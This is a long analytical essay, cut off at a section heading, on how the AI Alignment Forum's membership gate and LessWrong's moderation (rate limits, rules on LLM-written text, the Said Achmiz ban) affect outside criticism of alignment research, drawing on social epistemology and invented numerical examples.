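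Moderators review about twenty posts and comments from newish users every day, according to *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, a moderator's guide to the limits on how often people can write. They are especially strict with newcomers who write about AI, because public interest in the subject has brought so many of them to the site. The guide advises people who get downvotes when writing about AI to ask questions in a thread for beginners. That is reasonable advice for most of them, but outsiders who want to criticize a Forum article also have to write about AI.

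The stricter treatment dates from around 2023. In the discussion of *LW team is adjusting moderation policy*, someone proposed telling newcomers to read up on a familiar argument and return when they were confident they weren't repeating "the last dozen new users." Moderators with twenty items to read have good reason to want this, but a reviewer in a hurry may mistake a new objection for an old one it resembles.

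The moderators keep rejected posts on a separate public page. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member describes reading the moderators' comments there to learn what wasn't acceptable, and being surprised by how many posts they had rejected as known or suspected machine writing. Zack Davis's roughly 18,000-word *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026) attacks the moderators but supports keeping these posts off the main site.

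One rejected newcomer, whose first post proposed a way to measure AI alignment, wrote elsewhere that a moderator had declined to read it closely enough to judge it and did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The newcomer said they then tried an open discussion thread and were banned. This is only the newcomer's account. A reader who looked at the rejected post found it scattered and very hard to follow, and the newcomer agreed that it could have been better organized.

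### Text written with a language model

LessWrong's first rule on AI-assisted writing was that people should spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They also had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The team admits that the last requirement was close to a ban in practice, which moderators enforced "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users."

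The 2026 policy replaced this with a labelling rule. Writers must put text from a language model in a marked block that names the model. The rule also covers text that a person drafted and a model substantially revised, or that a model drafted and a person revised. People can still use a model for light editing or to research facts and arguments, provided they write the text themselves. The team now automatically rejects posts that score too high on its detector, whether the author is new or approved, and it planned to lower the threshold. The team mentioned only posts, so it is unclear whether critical comments go through the same check.

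The team's main argument is that readers treat a post as testimony. If a reader asks why an author is so confident of a claim, it doesn't help to learn that a model added the sentence and the author doesn't really believe it. The same problem applies to criticism, because an author may spend an hour answering an objection that nobody holds.

The other argument is about quality. In the discussion of *Policy for LLM writing on LessWrong* (2025), a commenter asked why the site shouldn't welcome a wholly machine-written post that was as good as a person's. The reply was that this might be fine in theory, but people who can't write well usually can't judge writing well either, and the machine-written posts LessWrong received were much worse on average.

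Established authors can negotiate with moderators. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, dictates rough drafts, has a model write them up in his style and edits the result. He worried that he would have to label several of his popular posts as machine-written. Moderators told him the posts were fine and the detector had given them a score of zero. One moderator offered to let people ask the team for permission to leave the label off heavily edited text they stood behind, but also said they did not trust "the daily deluge of new users" to judge their own text. A newcomer who writes the way Nanda does could also ask, but is less likely to know about the offer.

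### Votes and the two kinds of karma

Once a comment is up, other users vote on it. Votes from people with more karma count for more, and anyone can cast a strong vote by holding down the button. One user who had run into the limits complained that this made a person's opinion count six or more times as much. Votes are anonymous even to administrators, except when they suspect serious abuse and look at them.

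Readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. Agreement votes don't change its karma or count towards the limits on how often its author can write, so in principle readers can reject an objection and still reward the critic for making it well. One user argued that in practice, people who see a negative agreement score then downvote the comment too. Nobody in the discussion gave figures for how often this happens.

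The Forum also has a separate karma score. On LessWrong, a user's main karma combines votes from both sites, and a smaller figure beside it shows their Forum karma. The team wanted Forum karma to reflect more closely what technical researchers thought, so upvotes from non-members who have never had anything promoted don't count toward it.

The user who complained in 2018 about visible status on LessWrong was objecting to the marks for this second score, and asked the team not to rub in non-members' "lack of worth." Another user hoped everyone would eventually be able to design their own karma scores, so the Forum's score would be just one of many ways to filter the same site.

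### How downvotes slow a critic down

LessWrong's software limits how often people with low karma can write. It looks at their total karma and at their recent karma, meaning the votes other people have cast on their last 20 posts and comments. The latest published list of limits appears to be the one from 25 January 2025, which sets these limits on comments:

| Karma | Comments allowed | Downvoters required |
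|---|---|---|
| Total below 5 | 3 a day | None |
| Total of −1 or lower | 1 a day | None |
| Recent karma of 1 or lower, total below 2,000 | 3 a day | None |
| Recent karma of −1 or lower | 1 an hour | 3 |
| Recent karma of −5 or lower | 1 a day | 4 |
| Recent karma of −15 or lower, total of 500 or lower | 1 every three days | 4 |
| Past month's karma of −30 or lower, total of −1 or lower | 1 a week | 5 |

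The team added a note that the escalating limits now apply only to people with negative total karma, but the list includes this condition for only some of the limits. Similar rules restrict posts.

Suppose a statistician gets her first comment approved and earns three karma points. She then points out a mistake in a popular alignment article, and three experienced users strongly downvote her criticism, taking off six points each. Her total and recent karma both fall to −15.

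The comment remains public, but it appears near the bottom for people who sort replies by score, so Forum members who might have promoted it are less likely to see it. She can now write only one comment a day, including under her own posts, and one post every two weeks. If the article's author and another reader each ask her a question, one of them has to wait until the next day for an answer.

If a fourth person adds an ordinary downvote, she drops to one comment every three days. At that rate, if she writes no posts, the objection would stay among her last 20 contributions for about two months. Upvotes would help sooner, since two points would get her back to one comment a day, though she would need 16 to bring her total up to zero.

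A single strong downvote could have started this by taking her karma from 3 to −3. When a user complained that one person could silence an opinion they disliked, a moderator answered that the minimum number of downvoters prevented this. That is true of most limits on recent karma, but the limit for negative total karma has no such minimum. The guide compares it to a spam filter and includes an apology that it will sometimes be unfair to people who post in good faith.

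An established user with 3,000 points could make the same objection, lose the same 18 points and hardly notice. The limits therefore affect new users most, whatever they believe. They could still affect new users who disagree with LessWrong more than those who agree.

The guide's author doubts that dissent is usually the problem. They say that poor contrarian comments get downvoted but good ones tend to do very well. Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was the most upvoted post on the site for a long time. Paul Christiano's list of disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, was also popular. But Karnofsky and Christiano were well known to the site's readers, so their success is weak evidence about how an unknown statistician would do.

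The guide's author also says that poor comments that agree with the consensus usually get a few upvotes. If so, a newcomer who writes mediocre comments keeps full access if they support the site's usual views, but soon has to wait a day between replies if they oppose them. This is a bias against dissent, even if everyone votes fairly on the best work.

One user said they had waited seven days to describe what happened after they criticized a very long post. They had explained that they used AI to help write the criticism, and received downvotes that they believed came from one person. A moderator saw no sign of this, but called such a harsh limit on the user after a single exchange "quite bad" and promised to raise it with the team.

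Another user offered satirical tips for staying within the rules, such as not stating a correct fact unless enough people already know it. The guide's author conceded that the system probably shouldn't have limited this user, and explained that people who write a lot collect a few downvoters even if most readers like their work. They may already have the minimum number of downvoters, so that one strong downvote triggers the limit.

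The author also admitted that voters struggle to judge technical claims, because cranks make technical-looking claims too, and that a site full of cranks drives serious researchers away. The author suggested a separate button for readers who thought someone should comment less, but the user replied that voters wouldn't check the person's history before pressing it. Voters are likely to misjudge a comment like the statistician's objection.

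The moderators argue that automatic limits are milder than a ban and save time. The team also holds that it owes long-standing users an explanation when it limits them, but owes new users relatively little. That is an understandable way to ration moderators' time, but it leaves the people least familiar with the site to work out for themselves what they did wrong.

### When authors shut out a critic

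Authors can ban particular users from commenting on their posts. According to Davis, a user needs 50 karma to ban someone from their personal blog posts on LessWrong, and 2,000 to do so on posts that the site features on its front page. *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* announced these powers in 2018. Authors can also delete comments. Benjamin Hoffman, frustrated by a long argument under one of his posts, planned to adopt a moderation policy called "Reign of terror" and delete any similar threads in future.

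A Forum author could presumably use the same powers on LessWrong's copy of an article. Outsiders would then lose the only place where their objections were sure to appear under the article.

Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator, defended these bans in 2023. He said that some people are unbearable to one author and agreeable to another, so banning them from the whole site would be excessive. He also argued that authors need to enjoy using the site and don't owe critics a share of their audience. Someone who can't comment can still publish their own post or write on their "shortform", a page where each user collects brief remarks. Arnold acknowledged that this was less convenient for critics, but thought the inconvenience was justified to keep authors writing.

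Arnold was more worried about posts that try to change how everyone on the site behaves. Duncan Sabien, a prominent author, had written one that Arnold considered a thinly veiled attack on the commenter Said Achmiz, who could not reply on the post. Arnold was inclined to require anyone writing such a post to let everyone comment.

### The ban of Said Achmiz

Achmiz had been commenting on LessWrong since 2010. He also built GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read the site, and was known for asking authors to define their terms and give examples. Habryka banned him for three years in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), which the site's podcast, LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), dates to 22 August 2025.

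Habryka wrote that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented. Moderators had warned him in about 2017 and again in 2018. In 2023, after a dispute between Achmiz and Sabien, the team banned both men until they negotiated a settlement. *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads* describes them as probably among the five users who had attracted the most complaints since the site's relaunch. The team later limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. A commenter thought this dispute had led to the later ban, but Habryka replied that it had played no substantial part.

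According to the announcement, Achmiz would ask a short question that seemed to imply the author had done something wrong. The author would write a long answer, and Achmiz would find it inadequate. When someone asked, after several rounds of this, what he was accusing the author of, Achmiz would say he was only discussing the subject. Habryka estimated that answering a critical comment takes about five times as long as writing one, so a persistent critic can wear out almost any author, however good the article is.

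He thought voting didn't solve this. He believed that a few replies into an argument, nearly all the votes came from moderators and a handful of very active users, whose views the author could mistake for everyone's. But he had not looked at the voting data and said he wasn't confident.

Habryka also didn't think authors could simply ignore Achmiz. In 2020 Achmiz wrote that authors always had to answer requests for clarification, and that readers should take silence as ignorance. When authors banned him from their posts, he criticized them for it elsewhere on the site. According to Habryka, Achmiz stopped for a few months after the 2023 limit and then began again.

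Habryka justified the severity of the punishment with an argument from economics that penalties must be larger when offenders are rarely caught. Someone who expects to be caught one time in ten, for example, is deterred only by a penalty more than ten times what they gain. He thought veiled aggression was hard to catch and so deserved a harsher penalty than open rudeness. But the argument works only if the moderators have caught the right person, and when an offence is hard to detect, they can easily see it where there is none.

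In 2023 Arnold, one of the moderators, wrote that most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and good, and that he was valuable for resisting intellectual fads. Habryka said that Achmiz's work on GreaterWrong and other sites had made the team much slower to ban him. Habryka considered appointing independent judges, but decided that they would have little stake in the result and that he should take responsibility himself. Anyone who disagreed could only complain, leave the site or try to get him removed as its head.

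Davis, a friend of Achmiz, published his critique on 30 May 2026. He thought the site-wide ban was unnecessary because authors could already ban Achmiz themselves, and eight had done so. Two users who disliked Achmiz's comments had said much the same in 2023. One opposed site-wide bans for causing discomfort, and the other thought authors' own bans were a good solution. Davis also found nothing wrong with what Achmiz had written on his own page, such as a note that he could no longer reply in a discussion he had been part of.

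Habryka had claimed that Achmiz was a top reason many leading authors avoided the site. Davis checked two of the names Habryka had given. The blogger Scott Alexander said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Jacob Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative feelings about Achmiz had "flipped entirely to become positive." Habryka recalled discussing Achmiz with both. Alexander didn't remember this but said he trusted Habryka's account. Sabien had withheld a post because of Achmiz, and several other authors had complained, but the claim about many leading authors looks exaggerated. Habryka says he would have made the same decision without complaints from prominent authors.

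Davis also argued that the announcement misrepresented Achmiz's views. Achmiz had clarified on the same day in 2020 that the author didn't personally have to reply, as long as somebody answered the question somewhere. In 2023 he told people to downvote and ignore any comment they thought was bad, including his own. These statements weaken Habryka's case that authors couldn't ignore him. But an author who thinks a question is foolish may worry that other readers will take silence as an admission. Achmiz's clarification was also deep in a thread that most readers would never see.

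The most important objection for other critics concerns how they can express a low opinion of someone's work. Habryka had said that the problem with Achmiz was hidden aggression and that users were free to express negative judgements. Yet when Davis accused people of "pathetic cry-bullying" in a moderation thread, Habryka warned him that such language elsewhere would get him banned. Critics can still say plainly that an argument is wrong, without insinuation or insult. But the announcement also says that commenters are partly responsible for what others consistently read into their words, and that asking many questions the moderators consider of little value probably does more harm than good. An outsider can't easily predict how the moderators will apply these standards.

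Vaniver, replying for the moderators, said they disagreed with Davis about what helps people find the truth. He thought a minimum standard of courtesy helped by keeping people involved, as he believed it had in the early Royal Society. He said the team had spent years asking Achmiz to be easier to deal with before telling him to go elsewhere.

Habryka had promised that users could publish posts disagreeing with his decisions. But when a user called Sting posted a question asking which leading authors Achmiz had driven away, Habryka hid the post from the site's listings and moved the question to the comments under his announcement. He said he didn't want to spend another hundred hours arguing about the ban in separate posts. Davis looked through 80 unlisted posts and found no comparable case of moderators hiding an established user's post over that user's objections. Davis's own critique did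 appear on LessWrong as a full post and reached a score of at least 70.

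## Whether the gate improves the quality of criticism

The argument for the gate is that forums that let anyone comment fill up with weak comments, and good researchers then leave or never join. A site that shows only selected comments would therefore gain more good criticism than it loses. Habryka and Demski both made roughly this argument in 2021. Whether they were right depends on how bad an open site would be, how many researchers would stay away from it, and how well members and administrators choose what to promote.

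### Would an open forum drive researchers away?

The gate should be credited only with what it adds to LessWrong's own filters, because the realistic alternative is LessWrong rather than a typical open comment section, where the comments are poor. LessWrong's moderators already check newcomers, and its readers vote on everything. Habryka called its comments some of the best on the internet, though worse on average than the Forum's.

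Some of the noise is also easy to ignore. The public replies to the Forum's FAQ include one from an account called AI_Symbiote, interested in integrating AI into human consciousness through neural interfaces, and another that just compliments the art. A researcher can skip both in a few seconds and go on to useful replies, such as one reader's report that the outdated reading list had misled them as a newcomer. A long technical objection with a subtle mistake takes much longer to deal with, because someone may have to work through the whole thing to find out that it's wrong.

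The main evidence that researchers would stay away from an open forum is still Habryka's recollection that almost everyone the team consulted refused to take part in one. He didn't say exactly what the team had asked, and people don't always do what they tell a developer they will do. By one user's account, many researchers on the 2015 forum had already moved to LessWrong, which was open, though they may have disliked some of the comments there.

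The gate also gives researchers only limited protection from open comments, because every Forum post also appears on LessWrong. An author who can't stand those comments can avoid reading them but can't prevent them. Such an author may only want a page without weak comments, but almost any good way of hiding them might have achieved that.

The AI Alignment Forum's team says in its FAQ that it also vets people heavily so that researchers who share a technical and conceptual background can work together. A member can then write a short objection without first explaining the basics, which could improve criticism even if the gate hid no bad comments.

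Habryka also worried about the moderators, because people get angry at whoever controls quality on a site. He expected that without clever ways to reduce the work, the team would either lower its standards drastically or burn out and close the Forum off completely. He said this had happened to the vast majority of similar forums, but named none. The worry is reasonable and is a reason to save moderators' time, but reading every outsider's submission also takes time.

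The amount of activity on the Forum is weak evidence too. By August 2021, the Forum had about twice as many posts and nearly three times as many comments as the beta invitees had forecast. But the invitees had forecast only their own writing, and the comment count includes authors' replies to their own critics. The figures show that a gated forum could stay active, but not that an open one would have become inactive or that any of the comments were good.

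### What readers gain and lose

An invented example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose non-members write 200 comments under LessWrong's copies of Forum articles, and 20 of them are valuable. Members and administrators promote 12 of the valuable comments (60%) and 9 of the other 180 (5%). Of the 21 comments that then appear on the Forum, 57% are valuable, compared with 10% of the 200 on LessWrong, but Forum readers miss 8 valuable comments.

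At two minutes each, the comments promoted to the Forum would take 42 minutes to read, and all 200 on LessWrong would take six hours and 40 minutes. Researchers who say they want a high ratio of signal to noise are asking for something like this saving of time.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Valuable comments among the 200 | Valuable ones promoted | Weak ones promoted | Share of promoted comments that are valuable | Valuable ones missed |
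|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 20 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 8 |
| LessWrong's comments are much better | 80 | 48 | 6 | 89% | 32 |
| Promoters overlook more good comments | 20 | 6 | 9 | 40% | 14 |

If 80 of the 200 comments are good, the gate only slightly more than doubles the share of good ones, from 40% to 89%, and Forum readers miss 32 of them. In the original example, the gate raised the share almost sixfold and readers missed eight. So the better LessWrong's comments are, the less the gate helps and the more good comments Forum readers miss. Praise for LessWrong therefore weakens the case for the gate.

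The comparison also overstates the gate's benefit, because readers can sort LessWrong's comments by score instead of reading them in random order. If the 21 highest-scoring comments also included 12 valuable ones, sorting would give readers the same result without a gate. Nobody seems to have published a check of this.

Good comments also differ in importance. A researcher who misses eight helpful suggestions loses little, but one who misses the only comment showing that a proof fails may spend months building on it. If that comment has a 60% chance of promotion, there is a 40% chance that the Forum's readers never see it. If three people report the error, each with an independent 60% chance of promotion, the chance that none is promoted falls to about 6%. But a member who didn't understand the first objection probably won't understand the others, so the true risk is between 6% and 40%.

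But the gate may also attract good critics. If it persuades researchers to write eight valuable comments they wouldn't otherwise have written, Forum readers will see as many good comments as they would on an open site, and far fewer bad ones. One or two keen researchers could write that many. The case for the gate therefore depends heavily on the claim that researchers would stay away from an open forum, which is the claim with the weakest evidence.

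### Goldman and Coady on filtering

Philosophers have had much the same argument about newspapers and blogs. In a review of David Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) explains that Alvin Goldman preferred newspapers because they filter material before they publish it. They employ fact-checkers, require more than one source for a story and limit the use of anonymous sources. Goldman is a leading figure in social epistemology, which studies how social arrangements affect what people know.

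The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued in 2005 that blogs were better than newspapers at correcting errors. He said that millions of bloggers and commenters pool what they know, much as a market combines the knowledge of many people without anyone in charge. A correction also spreads almost at once, while a newspaper may take weeks to print one. Goldman replied in *The Social Epistemology of Blogging* (2008) that bloggers depend on newspapers for much of what they check, as Posner himself had said. Goldman concluded that blogs don't deserve all the credit for the corrections, and that it is a mistake to compare the two as if they were independent.

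The Forum and LessWrong depend on each other. LessWrong's commenters correct articles that members wrote for the Forum, and the Forum's administrators consider reactions on LessWrong when they decide what to accept. If the comments on the Forum are better, LessWrong's voters deserve part of the credit. Without LessWrong, the Forum would need another way to sort its submissions.

In a radio interview, part of which a Greek website reposted as *Μια ενδιαφέρουσα συζήτηση για τα μπλογκ* ("An interesting discussion about blogs"), Goldman said he worried about blogs only to the extent that they might replace the conventional media. Someone with that worry could be fairly content with the present arrangement, in which readers have both a filtered site and an open one.

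Coady answered that newspapers apply their filters inconsistently. He also thought some of their habits made things worse, especially giving opposing positions equal time without judging which has better evidence. In his view, this had made political reporters a mouthpiece for the establishment and led to failures such as the reports of weapons of mass destruction before the Iraq war. Alexandra was convinced that the filters are inconsistent but thought Coady was too optimistic about blogs, because many bloggers are not open to rational argument and people can choose blogs that shield them from challenges to their beliefs.

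Coady's point applies to any filter, including the Forum's. A three-day deadline and a one-sentence explanation are good rules, but they don't show whether the administrators recognize a good objection.

He also distinguished between avoiding false beliefs and gaining true ones. A newspaper that prints only what it can prove will rarely mislead its readers, but it may leave them ignorant of a great deal. Coady's *What to Believe Now* argues that critics who count only the errors on the internet overlook the truths that people learn there. But he thought it misguided to compare blogs with scientific research, so his defence of blogs doesn't automatically extend to comments on research articles.

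Goldman (2009) accepted both aims in *Social Epistemology*, a general account of the subject. He ranked true belief above suspended judgement, and suspended judgement above false belief. He proposed judging an institution's rules mainly by where they leave people on this scale, with exceptions for things like privacy and military secrets.

One of Goldman's examples of a harmful filter was British libel law, which required newspapers to prove that their allegations were true. The European edition of the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Saudi Arabia was monitoring the bank accounts of prominent businesses to see whether anyone was using them to pass money to terrorists. One business sued, and the newspaper could not prove in open court what a secretive government was doing. Britain's highest court sided with the newspaper in 2006 because the story was in the public interest. Goldman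 thought the earlier practice, presumably meant to stop false stories, had also kept true ones out of print, and that the public would probably be better informed after the ruling.

On Goldman's scale, the value of hiding the 171 weak comments depends on how they would have affected the Forum's readers. A confused objection is more likely to bore a researcher than to deceive one, so most of the benefit is probably saved time. But some readers who miss the eight good comments will go on believing something false.

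But saving time can also help readers form true beliefs. Someone with an hour could read 30 of the 200 comments on LessWrong, and about three of them would be valuable if the order were random. In the same hour, that person could read everything promoted to the Forum, which includes 12 valuable comments. The gate helps this reader on Goldman's own terms. It hurts someone who relies on the Forum but would have been willing to spend the day reading all 200 comments.

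It also matters how well readers can judge arguments for themselves. A student essay, *Response to David Coady's “An Epistemic Defence of the Blogosphere”* (2014), argues that newspapers and blogs each vary so much in reliability that comparing the two categories is pointless, and that the important thing is whether people can tell good arguments from bad. If so, the Forum's members need the least protection from bad objections. Newcomers who use the site for reference need more, but they are also the least likely to notice when a good objection is missing.

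#### Promotion and rumour

Coady's defence of rumours, from the same book, applies even more closely to what members do when they promote a comment. He argued that people generally repeat a rumour only if they find it plausible, so a community filters out the implausible ones, and a rumour that has spread widely is more likely to be true. Alexandra objected that a claim can seem plausible to a group because it fits the group's other false beliefs.

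Alexandra accepted, though, that this kind of filtering works in some places. Researchers have studied workplace rumours since the 1940s and found that the rumours tend to be accurate and become more so over time. The suggested reasons are that the people concerned care about the subject, several of them usually have relevant information, and everyone in a small, stable group learns whom to trust.

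The Forum resembles a workplace in some of these ways. It had 50 to 100 members at the last public estimate. Many of them know one another's work, and they care whether the research is right. But office workers soon find out whether the rumoured layoffs happen, while nobody can yet check many claims about how future AI systems will behave. Members' sense of what is plausible is therefore probably more reliable for judging objections to a proof or an experiment than objections to the field's long-range assumptions.

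Coady's book contains an example of what a filter can miss. He wrote that Tom Ridge, a former US Homeland Security secretary, had admitted that the Bush administration manipulated terror alerts for political advantage. Another review, also titled *What to Believe Now*, traced this to a blog post, which claimed only that Ridge had been pushed to raise the alert level just before an election. The reviewer then read in Ridge's memoir that two senior officials had strongly urged raising the level and that Ridge had wondered whether politics was involved. His department unanimously opposed the idea, and the level was not raised.

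A defender of blogs had relied on a blog that exaggerated, and had exaggerated further himself. This seems to support Goldman, although the claim had also appeared in a book from an academic publisher. A reader caught the exaggeration after publication by looking up the source.

### Do the comments engage with details?

Checking of this kind seems to be rare on both the Forum and LessWrong. The most direct assessment comes from Rohin Shah, in a discussion that followed Habryka's call for reviews of alignment posts. Researchers had often told Habryka they wished the field had more of a review process, and he mentioned Shah as one of them.

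Shah replied that his opinion was mixed. He had complained that a lot of alignment work was conceptually confused or stated points without arguing for them, but he doubted reviews would fix this. He predicted, without much confidence, that reviewers on the two sites wouldn't engage well with the details, because commenters there mostly didn't. He also thought typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, felt the same way about a review process.

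Someone in the discussion suggested splitting a review into two parts, one about whether the research is worth doing and one about whether the details hold up. They thought academic reviewers usually cover both, while commenters on LessWrong and the Forum say a lot about the importance of the research and little about its methods. Shah said that academic reviewers focus mostly on the details. He found this more useful because he learns from a good check of the details how far to trust the evidence, while he usually already knows the big-picture arguments.

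This is one expert's impression, and he was talking about reviews, not the gate. But he knew both sites well and made no distinction between their comments. If the Forum's comments were much more careful than LessWrong's, he would probably have said so. Promoters can only choose among comments that people have written, so if nobody has checked an article's method, the Forum's readers won't see a check of it.

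Shah also explained why such checks are rare in public. He had recently written several technical reviews as comments, but guessed that they were of little value to anyone except the authors. The research he was more optimistic about usually appeared in papers, and he gave those authors feedback privately. He thought publishing this feedback might take ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and meet a higher standard. Another participant pointed out that reviewers sometimes go through an article in a private document before it appears. An article with few comments may therefore have had more scrutiny than it seems.

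The gate does little to reduce the drawbacks of criticizing work publicly. Forum comments are still public, so a careful researcher has the same reasons to prefer email.

Several people thought Shah was too pessimistic. A member of the LessWrong team found it self-defeating to complain about the quality of the work while assuming that no reviewer could do better, since Shah and Shlegeris presumably thought they reasoned better than at least some of the authors who frustrated them. The team member also looked at the five alignment posts with the most votes in LessWrong's annual review, in which users reconsider older posts, and guessed that at most two had the faults Shah described. Shah answered that he still wouldn't expect a random alignment researcher to write a very useful review of any of the five.

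That answer counts against a gate based on membership. If an average alignment researcher can't usefully review the field's most admired posts, working in the field is weak evidence that someone can write good criticism. The Forum requires more than working in the field, but its standard depends on whether existing members are excited by a person's own research, and someone can be very good at research without being good at checking other people's.

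Another participant disputed Shah's claim that reviewers would have to be more competent than authors, arguing that they only have to make different mistakes. Shah agreed that he had overstated the point, but he still didn't expect reviewers to catch the problems. If making different mistakes is enough, a statistician from outside the field could be very useful, because her training differs from the author's. Shah's doubts about commenters' knowledge of machine learning are a reason to filter out many of LessWrong's users, but not a reason to filter out the statistician.

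Adam Shimi began a project in 2021 to review Forum posts in depth, and Kirchner and others analysed alignment writing in 2022. Neither project compared the criticism that members promoted to the Forum with the criticism they left on LessWrong, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

### How someone could test the gate

Much of the data for this comparison is already public. A researcher could collect non-members' critical comments from LessWrong's copies of Forum articles and check which of them also appear on the Forum. They could then remove names, scores and any sign of promotion, and ask several experts to read each comment alongside the article and judge whether the objection is correct, whether it concerns a specific claim, and whether it would change the article's conclusion. Some of the experts should come from outside alignment, or the study will only measure whether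 the field's researchers agree with each other.

The study would have to estimate how many good comments the promoters missed, as well as how good the promoted ones were. Suppose members and administrators promoted 200 of 2,000 comments, and the experts rate 150 promoted comments and 150 others. They find 90 of the promoted comments valuable (60%) and 15 of the others (10%). Across all 2,000 comments, those rates imply 120 valuable comments among the 200 promoted and 180 among the 1,800 others. The promoters would have missed more good comments than they found, even though the promoted comments were much more likely to be valuable.

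Administrators could learn something with less effort by judging the same submissions separately. Goldman describes a similar idea that the economist Roger Koppl had for forensic laboratories. Typically, a single laboratory serves each jurisdiction, and its staff know that prosecutors would like them to report a match. In an experiment designed to resemble this situation, Koppl and his colleagues found that using three sources of reports instead of one cut the error rate by two-thirds. Goldman adds that it might help if each laboratory didn't know what the others reported.

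The Forum could test its filter by having two or three administrators independently judge the same batch of submissions, without seeing the reaction on LessWrong. If they often disagreed, a critic's chances would depend heavily on who was working that day. Agreement wouldn't prove that the filter was good, because the administrators might all be wrong in the same way.

To find out whether promotion improves the research, the team could take the submitted comments its administrators found hardest to decide on and accept half of them at random, leaving the rest on LessWrong as usual. It could then check whether authors were more likely to correct their articles when the objection appeared on the Forum. Authors' replies would be a poor measure, because a member's reply from the Forum automatically promotes the comment, so the reply may have caused the promotion.

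None of these tests would show whether researchers would leave an open forum. To test that, the team could choose half of all new articles at random for three months and show every LessWrong comment on them on the Forum. At the 2021 rate of about nine comments a day, members and promoted outsiders would write roughly 800 comments in that time. If members wrote much less under the open articles, that would be some evidence for what Habryka heard in his consultations. Three months might be too short to show the slow decline that Demski feared, so testing for that would require a longer trial.

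## Whether the gate narrows the set of recognized critics

Hase and Habryka disagreed in 2021 partly because they meant different things by "closed", as Hase noticed partway through *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. He meant that a stranger had no working route to membership, while Habryka seemed to mean that the site was strict about what its readers saw. Hase wanted to write in the threads where researchers were talking, without needing approval first. Habryka replied that people who commented on LessWrong got responses.

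A critic may not be allowed to write on the Forum, may not be seen by its readers, or may get no answer from its researchers. Hase was not allowed to write there. Forum readers don't see a LessWrong commenter's good objection if nobody promotes it. Kosoy, the researcher whose theory drew no comments for more than five weeks, could write on the Forum and was visible to its readers but got no answer.

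A critic without permission to post loses fairly little, because they can still use LessWrong and the review queue. The gate matters much more for who sees the criticism. It affects who answers less directly, since researchers who read only the Forum can't answer a comment they never see, but those who also read LessWrong can.

A recognized critic needs people to see and answer their criticism, but doesn't necessarily need permission to post on the Forum. Forum members may read and dispute a famous person's arguments even if that person has never written there.

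### How members' judgement can narrow the field

The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ* described the members in 2021 as researchers at a handful of organizations, including MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI, and their collaborators. These members' preferences affect which comments get promoted and who else becomes a member.

The gate can keep critics out even if nobody is prejudiced. Someone who has spent years on decision theory can quickly tell whether a comment about it is any good. If a comment relies on survey methods from psychology, the same person may not know whether it makes a brilliant point, a standard one or a mistake, so the safe choice is to leave it on LessWrong.

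Habryka told Hase that his record wasn't good enough, but thought the team might have "a particular blindspot" about transparency (interpretability) work. Such work was easier to publish in computer science journals than research on the mathematical foundations of agents, and it had more of an existing field to engage with. As a result, much of it was happening out of Habryka's view and, he thought, the other moderators' view. He had recently come to think the subject more important, and said he might later feel really silly for deciding that Hase didn't meet the bar.

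The moderators knew so little about the subject partly because it had an established academic literature. In most fields such a literature would help an applicant, because strangers could use it to check the applicant's work.

Interpretability later became one of the community's favourite subjects. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a model performs. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to the subject don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. These researchers would be useful critics on the Forum, since they know the older work. They also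 belong to the academic field Habryka said he hadn't been following.

Hase worried about an old boys' club because membership depended heavily on trust, and it is much easier to trust someone you already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for his own team, told Transformer that strangers needed a check that acquaintances didn't. Skipping the check saved time, and there is no sign that he wanted to keep anyone out. A moderator who admits people because their names are familiar saves time in the same way, but strangers have to wait.

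The invented example of 200 comments shows how an administrator could miss this. There, members and administrators promoted 12 of the 20 valuable comments. Suppose that 5 of the 20 came from critics in unfamiliar traditions, and only one of those reached the Forum:

| Source of the valuable comments | On LessWrong | Promoted | Share promoted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar critics | 15 | 11 | 73% | 4 |
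| Unfamiliar critics | 5 | 1 | 20% | 4 |
| Everyone | 20 | 12 | 60% | 8 |

With the same nine weak comments as before, 57% of the comments that reach the Forum are still valuable. An administrator who checked only the quality of promoted comments would miss that unfamiliar critics wrote a quarter of the valuable comments on LessWrong but only one in twelve of those on the Forum.

Repeating an objection would help familiar critics more than unfamiliar ones. If three familiar critics independently report the same error, each with a 73% chance of promotion, there is about a 2% chance that Forum readers never hear of it. For three unfamiliar critics with a 20% chance each, the chance is 51%.

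The imbalance could also grow, since promoted comments help people become members. If the team chose a new member at random from the people who wrote the 12 valuable comments, it would have a one in twelve chance of picking someone from an unfamiliar tradition. The new member would then help decide which comments to promote.

The harm depends on whether anyone else can make the missing objections. If the four lost comments repeat what familiar critics have already said, readers lose little. Nobody appears to have measured the difference in promotion rates or how often lost comments make points no one else has made.

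### Eight criticisms and where they went

Well-known criticisms of alignment research, and of the arguments for it, give some idea of whether the gate narrows the set of recognized critics in practice. The eight criticisms here come from both insiders and outsiders, but they are not a random sample.

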